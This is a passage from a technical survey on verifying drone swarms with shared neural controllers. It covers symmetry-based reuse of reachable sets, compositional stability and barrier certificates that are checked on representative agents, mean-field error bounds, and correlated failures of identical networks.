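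For a car with a conventional controller and a plan of 458 legs, SceneChecker needed only one reachability calculation and finished the check in 4.2 minutes, while DryVR alone took 71. Computing the reachable set took only about two seconds of the 4.2 minutes, so a much faster reachability method would hardly have shortened the check. On a plan with 520 legs and more obstacles, SceneChecker needed ten splits and 39 calculations, but still took 8.7 minutes instead of 96.

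Sibai, Li and Mitra's *SceneChecker* preprint (2020) reports a 20-fold speed-up in its abstract, but its main text describes this as the maximum. The published version reports an average speed-up of 14-fold. In the 16 published comparisons that both SceneChecker and the standalone tool finished, the speed-up ranges from about 2-fold to 22-fold, with a simple mean of about 11-fold.

### The neural-controlled quadrotor

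SceneChecker's tests also included a quadrotor whose network has two hidden layers of 20 units and chooses among eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. The network was trained to imitate a slower conventional controller. These are the total times in minutes:

| Legs in the plan | DryVR alone | SceneChecker without merging | Merging by shifts | Merging by shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
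| 140 | 5.22 | 10.50 | 1.38 | 3.55 |
| 458 | 52.56 | 130.95 | 16.88 | 12.70 |
| 520 | 61.31 | 74.15 | 5.34 | 7.43 |

The reported 13-fold gain is a reduction from 74.15 to 5.34 minutes. Both times are for SceneChecker, and its gain over DryVR alone is about 11-fold. The 13-fold gain came from using only shifts, which merged the 520 legs into seven. Adding rotations merged them into one, but the resulting model was too coarse, and SceneChecker had to split it four times.

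The drone's original network did not have rotation symmetry. Its input is the difference between the drone's state and the planned path, so shifting both leaves the output unchanged. But rotating both does not rotate the output correctly, and the preprint gives a counterexample. Sibai and colleagues so added canonicalisation to the controller, which makes the network always work in the common frame. They also made the car's neural controller rotation symmetric. The results with rotations therefore apply only to the altered controllers, and an engineer relying on them has to make the same change to the real drone's controller.

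SceneChecker also does not check the symmetry its user declares. Sibai and colleagues verified the equivariance condition by hand for their own models. For models available only as simulators, they suggest sampling, which cannot prove a symmetry. If a user declared rotation symmetry for the original quadrotor network, SceneChecker might compute a safe tube for an eastward leg, apply it to a northward leg, and wrongly report the northward leg as safe when the quadrotor would hit a mast there.

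For the neural controllers, DryVR computes reachable sets from randomly sampled flights, so the results vary between runs and depend on whether the samples are representative. The 13-fold gain is therefore evidence that merging saves time, but not that the neural quadrotor can never crash. Sibai and colleagues also tried two tools designed for neural controllers, but Verisig took half an hour or longer for fewer than five legs, and NNV produced sets too large to be useful.

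### Drones that react to their neighbours

CacheReach assumes that agents do not interact, and SceneChecker's authors leave interacting agents to future work. In most learned swarms, the policy reacts to neighbours, so drone A's motion depends on drone B's state as well:

dx_A/dt = f(x_A, x_B, p)

Suppose B flies ten metres to A's right, and A's network responds by steering slightly left. If the verifier moves A's tube to a leg 200 metres away but leaves B where it is, A has no neighbour in range on the new leg and flies straight. The two legs look identical in the common frame but need different tubes, so a cache that records only A's own starting state would return the wrong tube for the second leg.

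If B moves along with A, the symmetry holds again:

f(γ(x_A), γ(x_B), ρ(p)) = Dγ(x_A) · f(x_A, x_B, p)

The verifier can therefore shift or rotate a tube for the whole formation. If eight drones fly a leg, turn a corner and fly an equal leg in the same arrangement, one calculation covers both legs. But the verifier can no longer reuse one drone's tube for another, and the first tube has 48 coordinates instead of six. Reuse also becomes rarer as the formation grows, because every drone's starting state must lie within the stored set. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of doing so, all eight would do so 0.4 per cent of the time.

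Groups that stay out of each other's sensor range can still share tubes. Suppose two groups of four identical drones fly the same formation in different parts of a field. The verifier can compute one tube for four drones, move it to both places, and check that the copies always stay farther apart than the sensor range. If they do, no drone reacts to the other group, so the verifier can treat the groups separately.

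Symmetry of the whole formation can also remove coordinates. Sibai and Mitra describe earlier work by Maidens and colleagues on whether two vehicles moving in a plane would collide. Each vehicle has two position coordinates and a heading, but only three relative coordinates matter. Using these instead of the six absolute coordinates made the calculation orders of magnitude faster. *NeHMO* (2026) uses the same relative coordinates for two vehicles and adds a mirror symmetry, so the results for half of the relative states determine the results for the other half.

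Symmetry removes a much smaller share of the coordinates in larger swarms. Shifts remove three coordinates and rotation about the vertical removes one, whatever the number of drones, so two drones in space go from 12 coordinates to 8, but ten drones only go from 60 to 56. Any obstacles or targets must also move with the formation, or the verifier has to keep the absolute positions.

### Tools from 2025 and 2026

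Much of the later work on this kind of reuse is about designing controllers. *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (2024) computes reachable sets in advance and transforms them while searching for a controller. *Leveraging Equivariances and Symmetries in the Control Barrier Function Synthesis* (2025) derives a safety function's values in some states from its known values in others.

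A tube can also describe only a vehicle's deviation from its planned path. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) computes such tubes for single vehicles with conventional controllers. In real quadrotor flights, the tube contained every measured error in the drone's orientation. The paper computes each tube for one planned path, but its error equation depends on the path only through the planned control inputs. The same tube should therefore hold if the path is shifted or turned about the vertical, provided the controller, starting errors and disturbance limits stay the same. The sets are zonotopes, many-sided shapes that can be rotated exactly, so turning them would not require enclosing them in larger boxes.

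Recomputing a tube can also take so little computation that reuse hardly matters. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, flew eight identical quadrotors outdoors. Each one repeatedly computed and broadcast the set of places it could be over the next four seconds, and the others took avoiding action if the sets overlapped. One round took about half a second, including 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for the radio broadcast. The calculation extrapolates from measured motion and does not analyse the policy, so it needs no symmetry, but it also gives no guarantee about what the policy will do later in the flight.

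*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) treats six interacting quadrotors, each attracted to the centre of the swarm, as one system with 72 coordinates. Parallel computing kept the calculation time for two seconds of flight close to that for a single quadrotor. In principle, a verifier could reuse the resulting reachable tube by shifting or rotating it for the whole formation.

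Li and Mitra later developed Verse, a tool for analysing several interacting vehicles. In *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) analysed seven cars in 90 seconds and verified in 6 seconds that two drones with neural controllers stay at least a metre apart. When they added a third drone and a forbidden zone, the analysis took 12 seconds and found that one drone could enter the zone while avoiding a collision. Verse saves time by exploring only the combinations of manoeuvres that can occur, not by using symmetry. Its vehicles react to one another only by switching manoeuvres, for example to change lanes when another car is ahead. Between switches, each vehicle's motion depends only on its own state and manoeuvre, so CacheReach's method of moving tubes from one vehicle to another could still work in Verse.

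Verse would have to treat each new observation as a switch, so a policy that reacts to its neighbours ten times a second would leave almost no time between switches. Each switch makes the over-approximation coarser. Li and colleagues measured this effect on a single simulated system whose controller took 100 samples a second. After one second, the reachable set was 105 times its original size when every sample counted as a switch, compared with 1.2 times when sampling was part of the continuous motion.

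## Stability certificates checked on one representative agent

When drones react to one another, a reachability calculation has to cover the whole formation at once. A certificate can avoid this. It is a function that proves the system is safe or stable if its values satisfy certain inequalities. In a swarm, each inequality may involve only one drone and its neighbours. If all drones run the same network, checking the inequality for one drone can cover the others.

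### A half-metre bound for any number of drones

Suppose drones fly in formation and each has a planned position. Drone i's deviation eᵢ is the distance in metres by which it is ahead of that position, or behind it if eᵢ is negative. In every control step, the deviation changes as follows:

eᵢ(t+1) = 0.5 × eᵢ(t) + 0.3 × (average deviation of its neighbours) + wᵢ(t)

The term wᵢ is noise of at most 0.1 m in either direction. If every drone is within 0.5 m of its planned position now, each will be within 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 m after the next step. So if all drones start within 0.5 m, they stay within that distance. The calculation does not depend on the number of drones.

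The argument looks circular, because drone A stays within the bound only if its neighbours do, and they do only if A does. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns against drawing conclusions directly from such implications. For example, "A is safe if B is safe" and "B is safe if A is safe" are both true when A and B crash into each other.

Induction over time removes the circularity, because the assumption about the neighbours at step t is used only to draw a conclusion about the drone at step t + 1. All drones are within the bound at step 0, and the calculation shows that if they are all within it at one step, they are all within it at the next, so they stay within it at every step.

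Continuous motion has no separate steps, so *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) divides time into short intervals and applies the induction to each in turn. This works if each agent keeps its guarantee for some minimum time after the last moment at which its neighbours were certain to keep theirs. The interval can be no longer than the shortest of these minimum times. Adding agents to a swarm of different agents could shorten it, but identical agents in identical surroundings all have the same minimum time, so adding more of them does not. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) covers systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, and finds that agents that influence each other in a loop need a stronger form of guarantee than agents in a one-way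 chain.

### When the gains add up to more than 1

The factors 0.5 and 0.3 are called gains. If M(t) is the largest deviation in the swarm, the same calculation gives M(t+1) ≤ 0.8 × M(t) + 0.1. A swarm that starts with deviations of up to 2 m therefore has deviations of at most 1.7 m after one step and about 0.66 m after ten, and the bound approaches 0.5 m over time.

If the neighbours' gain is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the gains add up to 1.1 and the argument fails. Starting from 0.5 m, the bound rises to 0.65 m after one step and 0.815 m after two. Real deviations can grow this fast too. If all drones are 0.5 m ahead and the noise pushes them all forward, each drone's deviation equals its neighbours' average and grows exactly as fast as the bound. Even when the gains add up to exactly 1, the noise can increase the deviation by 0.1 m in every step.

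In a column where each drone reacts only to the one in front, every drone can settle while the last drone's deviation still grows exponentially with the length of the column. Suppose there is no noise and the first drone stays 1 m ahead of its planned position. With a gain of 0.5 on a drone's own deviation and 0.6 on that of the drone in front, the second drone's deviation settles where e = 0.5e + 0.6, which is 1.2 m. The third settles at 1.44 m and the eleventh at 6.2 m. With the original gains, the second drone settles at 0.6 m and the third at 0.36 m, and the deviations shrink toward zero along the column.

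Control engineers call a system string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from one agent to the next. In a line of vehicles without this property, a slight change of speed can grow into a stop-and-go wave.

### A learned certificate for each agent

In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove string stability for agents with neural policies. In their definition, the largest deviation in the system has a bound that depends on the largest initial deviation and the largest disturbance, but not on the number of agents.

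Distance alone is rarely a good certificate. A drone that is 0.2 m off and flying outwards at 1 m/s will be further off after the next step, even if its policy is already braking hard. Zhou and colleagues therefore give each agent a function Vᵢ that turns its whole state, including velocity, into one number. This number is zero at the planned state and must lie between two increasing functions of the distance from it. For every agent, the certificate must satisfy

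Vᵢ(next state) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼ Vⱼ(current state) + ψ|dᵢ|, summed over agent i and its neighbours

Σ γᵢⱼ ≤ 1 − ε

where the γᵢⱼ are the gains, dᵢ is the disturbance, ψ is the strength of its effect, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The second line is the small-gain condition. Such conditions are older than neural certificates, and *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* derives one for any number of nonlinear systems connected in any way.

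The proof follows the same steps as the half-metre example. Let V(k) be the largest certificate value in the swarm after k steps. Apart from disturbances, it shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ε per step, so

V(k) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵏ V(0) + (ψ/ε) × (largest disturbance so far)

In the example, V is the size of the deviation, ψ is 1 and ε is 0.2, so the last term is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 m.

Zhou and colleagues train a network to serve as V and rescale the gains during training so that they always satisfy the small-gain condition. A neural network verifier then searches for states that violate the first inequality. If it finds one, they add slightly altered copies of that state to the training data and train again. This took two rounds for a line of vehicles, three for a drone formation and six for a microgrid (a small power network).

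The loop also retrains the policy, with a penalty for departing from the original. The proof therefore applies to the retrained policy, which may behave quite differently from the original. When the vehicle in front slowly sped up and slowed down by 7 m/s, the original policy amplified the speed error by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. The verified policy kept the factor at 0.993.

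The verifier uses a learned model of the physics, so the proof has to allow for the model's errors. Zhou and colleagues measure the largest error on a grid of states and add a margin for the points in between. The margin depends on a limit on how sharply the real dynamics can change, which they assume an engineer knows from the physics. They also check the inequality only in a bounded operating region, so the conclusion holds only if the initial deviations and disturbances are small enough to keep every agent inside it.

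### Which agents can share a certificate

Zhou and colleagues call two agents structurally equivalent if some relabelling of the whole network maps one to the other while preserving every agent's neighbours and dynamics. They prove that if a system has certificates of this kind, it also has certificates that are the same for all structurally equivalent agents. The result extends to closed loops in which all agents use the same feedback law, as they do when they share parameters.

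To illustrate the proof, suppose training has produced three different certificates, V₁, V₂ and V₃, one for each drone in a ring of three. The ring looks the same from every position, so the certificates remain valid if all three shift one or two places around it. A single new certificate can replace them. Its value for each drone is the largest of V₁, V₂ and V₃ at that drone's current state. Suppose V₂ is the largest for some drone after a step. In the arrangement where that drone has V₂, the inequality limits this value to a weighted sum of the drone's own and its neighbours' earlier values. None of these exceeds the new certificate's earlier value for the same drone, so the new certificate also satisfies the inequality. The gains may now vary with the state, but they still add up to at most 1 − ε.

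In principle, therefore, any swarm that has a certificate also has a shared one, although the shared function may need a larger network. In a ring of any size, a rotation can map any drone to any other, so all the drones belong to one class and the verifier needs to check only one of them.

In a chain where each drone reacts only to the one in front, no relabelling that preserves who follows whom can map the third drone to the fourth, because the third has two drones ahead of it and the fourth has three. The same is true of any other pair, so the theorem about equivalent agents cannot group any of the drones. But the third and fourth drones each follow one drone that runs the same network. The verifier can therefore require all followers to have the same certificate and check the inequality for one follower behind another. The first follower needs a separate check if the lead drone behaves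 differently.

In a column, unlike in a ring, requiring a common certificate can rule out certificates that would otherwise work. Suppose drone i's certificate in the column with gains of 0.5 and 0.6 is its deviation divided by 1.3ⁱ. The gain from the drone in front falls to 0.6/1.3 = 0.46, so the gains add up to 0.96 and satisfy the small-gain condition. These certificates prove that a column of any given length is stable, but converting the last drone's certificate value back into metres means multiplying by 1.3ⁿ, so the bound grows with the column. A common certificate excludes this rescaling and so makes the bound independent of the swarm's size, in addition to saving computation.

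Zhou and colleagues also prove that if the drones in a verified system do not react to an added drone, only the new drone needs checking. If the new drone has the same certificate and surroundings as the one in front of it, the verifier has already done that check. In a test where the added vehicles needed checking, they extended a verified platoon of five vehicles by another five. Verification took 61 seconds instead of 236, but the total including retraining fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds.

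### Matching neighbourhoods instead of whole networks

Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023) used this kind of local matching earlier, in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*. They consider a line of trucks in which each truck reacts to the one in front and the one behind. A truck's certificate value must fall whenever it is at least as large as each neighbour's value multiplied by a gain below 1. They argue that certificates for five trucks carry over to any longer line if the three middle trucks share one certificate and one controller.

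The example has a small gap. It uses the check for truck 3 of the short line to cover the second truck of the longer line. Both neighbours of truck 3 have the shared certificate, but the second truck follows the first, which may have a different certificate. If truck 2's check covers the second truck and truck 4's check covers the second-to-last, the gap closes and five checks are enough for a line of any length.

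Zhang and colleagues trained policies on five trucks and four drones and ran them on 100 of each without further training. They estimate that training a centralised controller for 100 drones would have taken about 250 hours. But they fitted the certificates to sampled states and never verified them, so they call the certificates only candidates. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a controller based on this method amplified the 7 m/s disturbance by a factor of 1.12, which violates string stability.

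Computer scientists had used the same distinction for discrete programs. Merging joint states saves little in a ring, because a ring has few symmetries. Namjoshi and Trefler (2012), in *Local Symmetry and Compositional Verification*, show that if the verifier instead considers each process together with its neighbours, it needs to check only a fixed set of representatives, so the amount of computation does not depend on the size of the ring. However, local checks may fail to prove a true property, because they leave out relationships between distant processes.

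Cheng and Farzan (2026), in *Complete Local Reasoning About Parameterized Programs Over Topologies*, reduce this disadvantage by checking several processes at once. In a line, all the middle processes have equivalent surroundings, and each end is a separate case. They prove that checking all the different arrangements of *k* + 1 processes is enough to determine whether a candidate invariant relating *k* processes holds for lines of every length. Some arrangements contain neighbours, and others contain processes that are far apart. For three processes there are 15 cases. Their method covers ordinary programs rather than neural policies.

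### How much computation the representatives save

Zhou and colleagues compared full retraining and verification with a method that checks only the representatives. These are the times in seconds, with a limit of four hours:

| System | Agents | All agents: verification | All agents: total | Representatives: verification | Representatives: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | 10 | 138 | 1,773 | 41 | 1,108 |
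| Vehicle platoon | 50 | – | timed out | 47 | 1,108 |
| Drone formation | 6 | – | timed out | 785 | 1,200 |
| Drone formation | 20 | – | timed out | 791 | 1,210 |
| Microgrid | 10 | – | timed out | 521 | 920 |
| Microgrid | 50 | – | timed out | 614 | 1,051 |

For ten vehicles, verification became 3.4 times faster, but most of the total time went into retraining. The paper's text describes the 1,108 seconds for 50 vehicles as verification time, but its results table lists this as the total time, with verification taking 47 seconds. Each figure is an average of three runs, and some vary a lot. The full check of a ten-vehicle platoon took 138 seconds in this test and 236 in the test with added vehicles. The platoon also includes human-driven vehicles, represented by a model of how people follow the car in front, so only some of the vehicles run a learned policy.

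The difference is clearer with the drones. In the test with an added drone, the full method took 706 seconds for four drones but reached the four-hour limit with six. With representatives, going from six drones to 20 added about ten seconds, far less than the variation between runs.

The time stays nearly constant because each check includes only one agent, its neighbours and the disturbance. Adding drones with the same surroundings neither creates a new class nor enlarges an existing check. The total computation therefore depends on the number of classes and the number of neighbours each representative has.

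A larger neighbourhood can make a check much harder, because the inequality contains a copy of the certificate network for every neighbour. The grid for measuring the model's error also grows. With six coordinates per drone and ten values per coordinate, it has 10¹² points for a drone with one neighbour and 10³⁶ for a drone with five, not counting coordinates for the disturbance. A star-shaped network, in which one hub exchanges information with all the other drones, has only two classes if those other drones are interchangeable. But they are all neighbours of the hub, so the hub's check still grows with the swarm.

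Much of the saving comes from splitting the problem into local checks, which does not require symmetry. In *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) verified neural certificates for ten connected oscillators with different parameters. They say the system's 20 coordinates are too many for current solvers to handle as a single problem. Their successful local checks took between 5 and 13 hours in total. If the oscillators had been identical and connected in the same way, checking one might have been enough. For discrete programs, *Symmetry Reduction for the Local Mu-Calculus* (2019) states that local checks can bring an exponential saving and that using representatives adds a linear one.

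### Changing neighbours and collisions

The 2025 method assumes that each agent always has the same neighbours. The induction in the half-metre example doesn't need this assumption. Every drone is within the bound, so it doesn't matter which neighbours a drone averages over in a given step. A verifier would still have to check each possible number of neighbours, because each gives the policy a different input.

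Crowding matters more if the policy adds up the neighbours' influence, as a Deep Sets network can. Suppose each neighbour has a gain of 0.1 and the drone's own gain is 0.5. With three neighbours the gains add up to 0.8, but with five they reach 1, and the proof fails. A drone might therefore be stable at the edge of a swarm and unstable in the middle.

A stability proof does not rule out collisions either. If two drones have planned positions 1 m apart, each can stay within its half-metre bound and still hit the other. The planned distance must be more than 1 m plus the width of a drone. When drones have no fixed formation, the verifier needs a different certificate, a barrier function h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The proof must show that h never falls below zero.

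*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) adds both changing neighbours and collision avoidance. Each agent's barrier function hᵢ depends on its own state and the states of the agents currently in range. The rate of change of hᵢ must be at least a weighted sum of the barrier values of the agent and its neighbours, where the neighbours' weights cannot be negative. If one agent's value reaches zero while the others are zero or above, the sum cannot be negative, so that agent's value cannot fall below zero.

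Training and verification for three vehicles took 2,223 seconds, and Zhou and colleagues reused the result for 30 and 300 vehicles. Full retraining took 7,207 seconds for six vehicles and timed out for 30. But the vehicles drove in a platoon and kept their order, so this test did not involve changing neighbours. The test with robots moving freely in a plane used only four, all simulated. Delays, disturbances and real hardware remain future work.

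Two of the paper's conditions also need correcting. Its theorem on reuse requires a one-to-one map from the agents of the new system to those of the old one, which cannot exist when the new system has 300 vehicles and the old one has three. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by matching neighbourhoods, which works if the vehicles share a certificate. The second condition is that h must be at least some fixed positive number in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. No continuous function can do this where the safe and unsafe sets meet, so a working check has to leave a gap between them.

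A guarantee proved for an exact barrier function can also fail when a neural network approximates that function. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) proves such a guarantee, but its controller uses a learned approximation. The approximation can be too high or too low, so the guarantee does not cover the controller.

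## Approximating a large swarm by its average

The certificates in the previous section limit how far any single drone can stray. A mean-field approximation instead gives an estimate of the share of the swarm in each state at each moment. This estimate usually becomes more accurate as the swarm grows, and calculating it takes no longer for 10,000 drones than for 100.

### One drone facing the distribution

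This approximation comes from physics, where it describes huge numbers of identical particles. According to *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026), the agents must be interchangeable, each must react to the others only through their distribution (the share of the swarm in each state), and no single agent may have much influence on another. One representative agent reacting to that distribution can then stand in for the whole swarm.

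Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, give a recursion for the distribution. In a slightly simplified form, it is

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) × π(a | s, μₜ) × P(s′ | s, a, μₜ), summed over all states s and actions a

Here μₜ(s) is the share of agents in state s at step t, π is the probability that the shared policy chooses action a in state s, and P is the probability that this action leads to state s′.

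For example, suppose every drone is either searching or waiting. At each step, a searching drone stops with probability 0.2, and a waiting drone starts with a probability equal to the share of drones that are waiting. If a share m is searching now, the share searching at the next step is approximately 0.8m + (1 − m)². Starting from one half, the share rises to 0.65, falls to 0.6425, and settles near 0.642. An exact count for 10,000 drones would need 10,001 states, while the approximation needs one number per step.

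### Why the error shrinks like 1/√N

If each of N drones independently turns left with probability one half, the share turning left has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. That is 0.05 for 100 drones and 0.005 for 10,000. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many drones.

In a closed loop, a deviation in one step also changes what the drones do in the next. Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, derive a recursion for this. For a single share it becomes

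variance(t+1) ≈ h² × variance(t) + λ/N

The term λ/N is the new randomness in each step, and h is the factor by which an existing deviation grows or shrinks. In the search example, h is about 0.08 near the settled share, so each step shrinks an existing deviation to about 8% of its size. The standard deviation stays near 0.043 for 100 drones and 0.0043 for 10,000. If h were above 1, deviations would grow with each step.

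The averaging only works if a drone reacts to a large part of the swarm. If a drone averages over its five nearest neighbours, the share it sees has a standard deviation of 0.5/√5 = 0.22, and adding drones farther away doesn't change that. Mondal and colleagues leave agents that interact only with certain neighbours to future work. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) partly addresses the problem with *mean-field subsampling*, in which the learner estimates the distribution from *k* sampled agents. With 4 local states and 20 sampled agents, storing shares instead of individual states cuts one factor in the size of the learner's table from about a trillion to 160,000. But a drone's nearest neighbours are not a random sample, since they fly in the same wind and past the same mast.

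### What the error bounds guarantee

The bound that Mondal and colleagues prove concerns the average reward per agent, added up over time, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before. For one class of agents, the difference between the real swarm and the limit is at most of the order

(√|X| + √|U|) / √N

where |X| is the number of local states and |U| the number of actions. The proof has two ingredients. Given the current states, the agents choose their actions independently, so each step adds a new error of order 1/√N. Errors from earlier steps grow by a factor of at most

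S = 1 + L_Q + L_P × (2 + L_Q)

per step. L_Q limits how sharply the policy can change with the distribution, and L_P does the same for the physics. The theorem requires γS < 1, so that discounting shrinks the errors faster than the loop enlarges them.

This condition is hard to meet for a drone. If L_Q and L_P are both only 0.1, S is 1.31 and γ must be below 0.76. At ten control steps a second, a reward one second ahead then counts for less than 7 per cent of an immediate one, so the theorem applies only when the drone's objective gives little weight to anything beyond the next second of flight.

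The theorem's constants are also large. For the coarse grid with 400 local states, five actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.7, and all the sensitivity limits at 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error below a tenth of the maximum reward only for swarms of about 27 million drones or more. The real error is probably far smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

An earlier bound in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020) has the same order and almost the same condition on discounting. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022) prove in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* that the order stays the same when the agents must satisfy constraints as well as maximise a reward.

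A fixed time limit can replace discounting, but errors may still build up. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) constructs games, with each agent pursuing its own reward, where the mean-field limit is a poor approximation over H steps unless the number of agents is of the order of 2ᴴ, which is about a thousand for ten steps and a million for twenty. These are worst cases, and cooperative swarms are a different problem, but errors build up by the same mechanism, with small deviations growing at every step. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) assumes that this growth is bounded, and so gets an error bound for games that increases only with the square of the number of steps.

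Simulation results look better than the worst cases. In *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2022), the percentage error, averaged over 25 random seeds, fell as the number of agents rose, even with a type of reward that the paper's theorem does not cover.

### Several classes of agent

If the swarm consists of several classes, such as scouts and leaders, the recursion needs one representative agent per class. The error then depends on what the agents react to. They may react to the combined distribution, in which each class counts according to its size, or to the distribution within each class separately. Without the constants, the bounds of Mondal and colleagues give these values for 1,000 agents:

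| Composition | Combined distribution: (1/N) Σ √Nₖ | Separate distributions: Σ 1/√Nₖ |
|---|---|---|
| One class of 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 990 scouts and 10 leaders | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| Ten classes of 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 classes of one | 1.0 | 1,000 |

Ten leaders are 1 per cent of the swarm, so unusual behaviour among them hardly changes the combined distribution. But if every scout reacts to the share of leaders turning left, it reacts to an average over only ten drones, which makes the bound ten times weaker. When every agent is its own class, neither bound improves as the swarm grows.

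### Model checking the limit

A model checker can use the limit to check properties of one agent in a large population. *On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking* (Latella, Loreti and Massink, 2013) does this for a computer worm. Each computer is susceptible, infected but not yet contagious, contagious, or patched. In every step, a susceptible computer catches the worm from outside with probability 0.1 and from the network with probability 0.2 times the share of computers that are contagious. The model checker can then compute, for example, how likely the worm is to become active on a particular computer within *k* steps.

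Each computer has four states, so eight computers have 4⁸ = 65,536 joint states. Checking this question exactly took 108 seconds with PRISM and 30 seconds with Latella and colleagues' tool. In the limit, the recursion determines the share of contagious computers at every step, so the check only has to track the four states of the chosen computer. Over 70 steps, there are fewer than 300 combinations of step and state, however many computers there are.

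Latella and colleagues prove that the limit gives the right verdict for a large enough population, provided that no probability in the limit exactly equals the threshold in the property. The theorem doesn't specify how large the population must be. *Fluid Model Checking* (2012), which proves the same kind of result for systems in continuous time, says that the known error bounds are "very loose" but that errors should be small in practice. *Fluid Model Checking of Timed Properties* (2015) relies on the same kind of limit. A positive verdict is therefore good evidence that a swarm of 500 drones has the property, but not a proof.

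The agents in the worm model follow hand-written rules. In principle, a shared network could easily replace those rules if its inputs were the drone's own state and the distribution. With one known starting distribution, the verifier would run the network once for each local state at each step, or 4,000 times for 400 local states and ten steps, without searching through combinations of on-off switches. If the starting distribution were uncertain, the verifier would again need bounds on the network's output.

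### A good average is not a safety proof

Fu and Dubey tested a planner that considers only the swarm's average behaviour (the mean-field limit) on simulated agents crossing a wall through three gaps on a 6 × 6 grid. At each step, the probability that more than 30 per cent of the agents crowd into the same gap must be at most 40 per cent. The planner set the average share at exactly 30 per cent because that earned the most reward. In 500 simulated runs for each swarm size, the highest violation rate was 38 per cent for 10 agents and 47 per cent for 100. A larger swarm stays closer to its average, but when that average is at the 30 per cent threshold, about half the outcomes are still above it.

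Their remedy is a margin based on Cantelli's inequality. If a share has standard deviation σ and its average is d below the limit, then

P(share exceeds the limit) ≤ σ² / (σ² + d²)

For a 40 per cent risk, the margin d must be at least 1.22σ. With this margin, violations fell to at most 12 per cent for 20 to 100 agents, and the reward was within 5 per cent of the original planner's. However, the policy was a simple formula, not a deep network. The calculated averages and variances are approximations, so a rigorous certificate needs proven limits on their errors. Fu and Dubey include such limits in their theorem. The guarantee applies to each step separately, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher.

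Cantelli's inequality gives very weak results for rare events. Suppose the average share in a gap is 20 per cent, the limit is 30 per cent, and the allowed risk is one in a million. The inequality then requires about 16 million drones. If the drones can be proved independent, Hoeffding's inequality applies and requires only 691.

Averages are even less informative about single drones. If each of 1,000 drones fails independently with probability 0.0001, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. For 10,000 drones it is 63 per cent. The expected share of failures is 0.01 per cent in both cases. As the swarm grows, the mean-field prediction of that share becomes more accurate, but the chance of at least one failure rises. For 1,000 drones, an error of order 1/√1000, or about 0.03, is also about 300 times the failure probability the engineer wants to check.

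The approximation doesn't work for collisions. The distribution shows how many drones are in a region but not whether two of them touch, and two drones about to collide strongly influence each other.

### Identical networks can fail together

The figure of 9.5 per cent assumes that the drones fail independently. Without that assumption, the union bound still limits the chance of at least one failure to 1,000 × 0.0001 = 10 per cent. Independence matters much more when estimating how many drones will fail at once.

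*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which all agents do the same thing with probability ρ and otherwise act independently. If ρ is 0.1, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 drones fails drops slightly, to 8.6 per cent, but the chance that all of them fail rises from 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ to one in 100,000. The 1/√N rule also no longer holds. In the left-turn example, the standard deviation is 0.165 for 100 drones and 0.158 for 10,000, and adding more drones does not bring it below that.

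Drones with the same weights can fail together because a network without randomness gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. If the network mistakes glare from a low sun for open sky, every drone facing west may make that mistake at the same time. An opponent who finds a pattern that fools one drone can use it on all of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes shared failures and shared security holes as a general risk of building many agents on similar models, and *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) notes that a group with almost perfectly correlated errors behaves like a single agent.

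*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a measurement in which three AI agents triaging cases made joint errors 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. That number doesn't apply to drones, whose errors depend on how similar their camera images and sensor readings are. Drones in a tight formation facing the same way probably have more correlated errors than drones spread over a valley.

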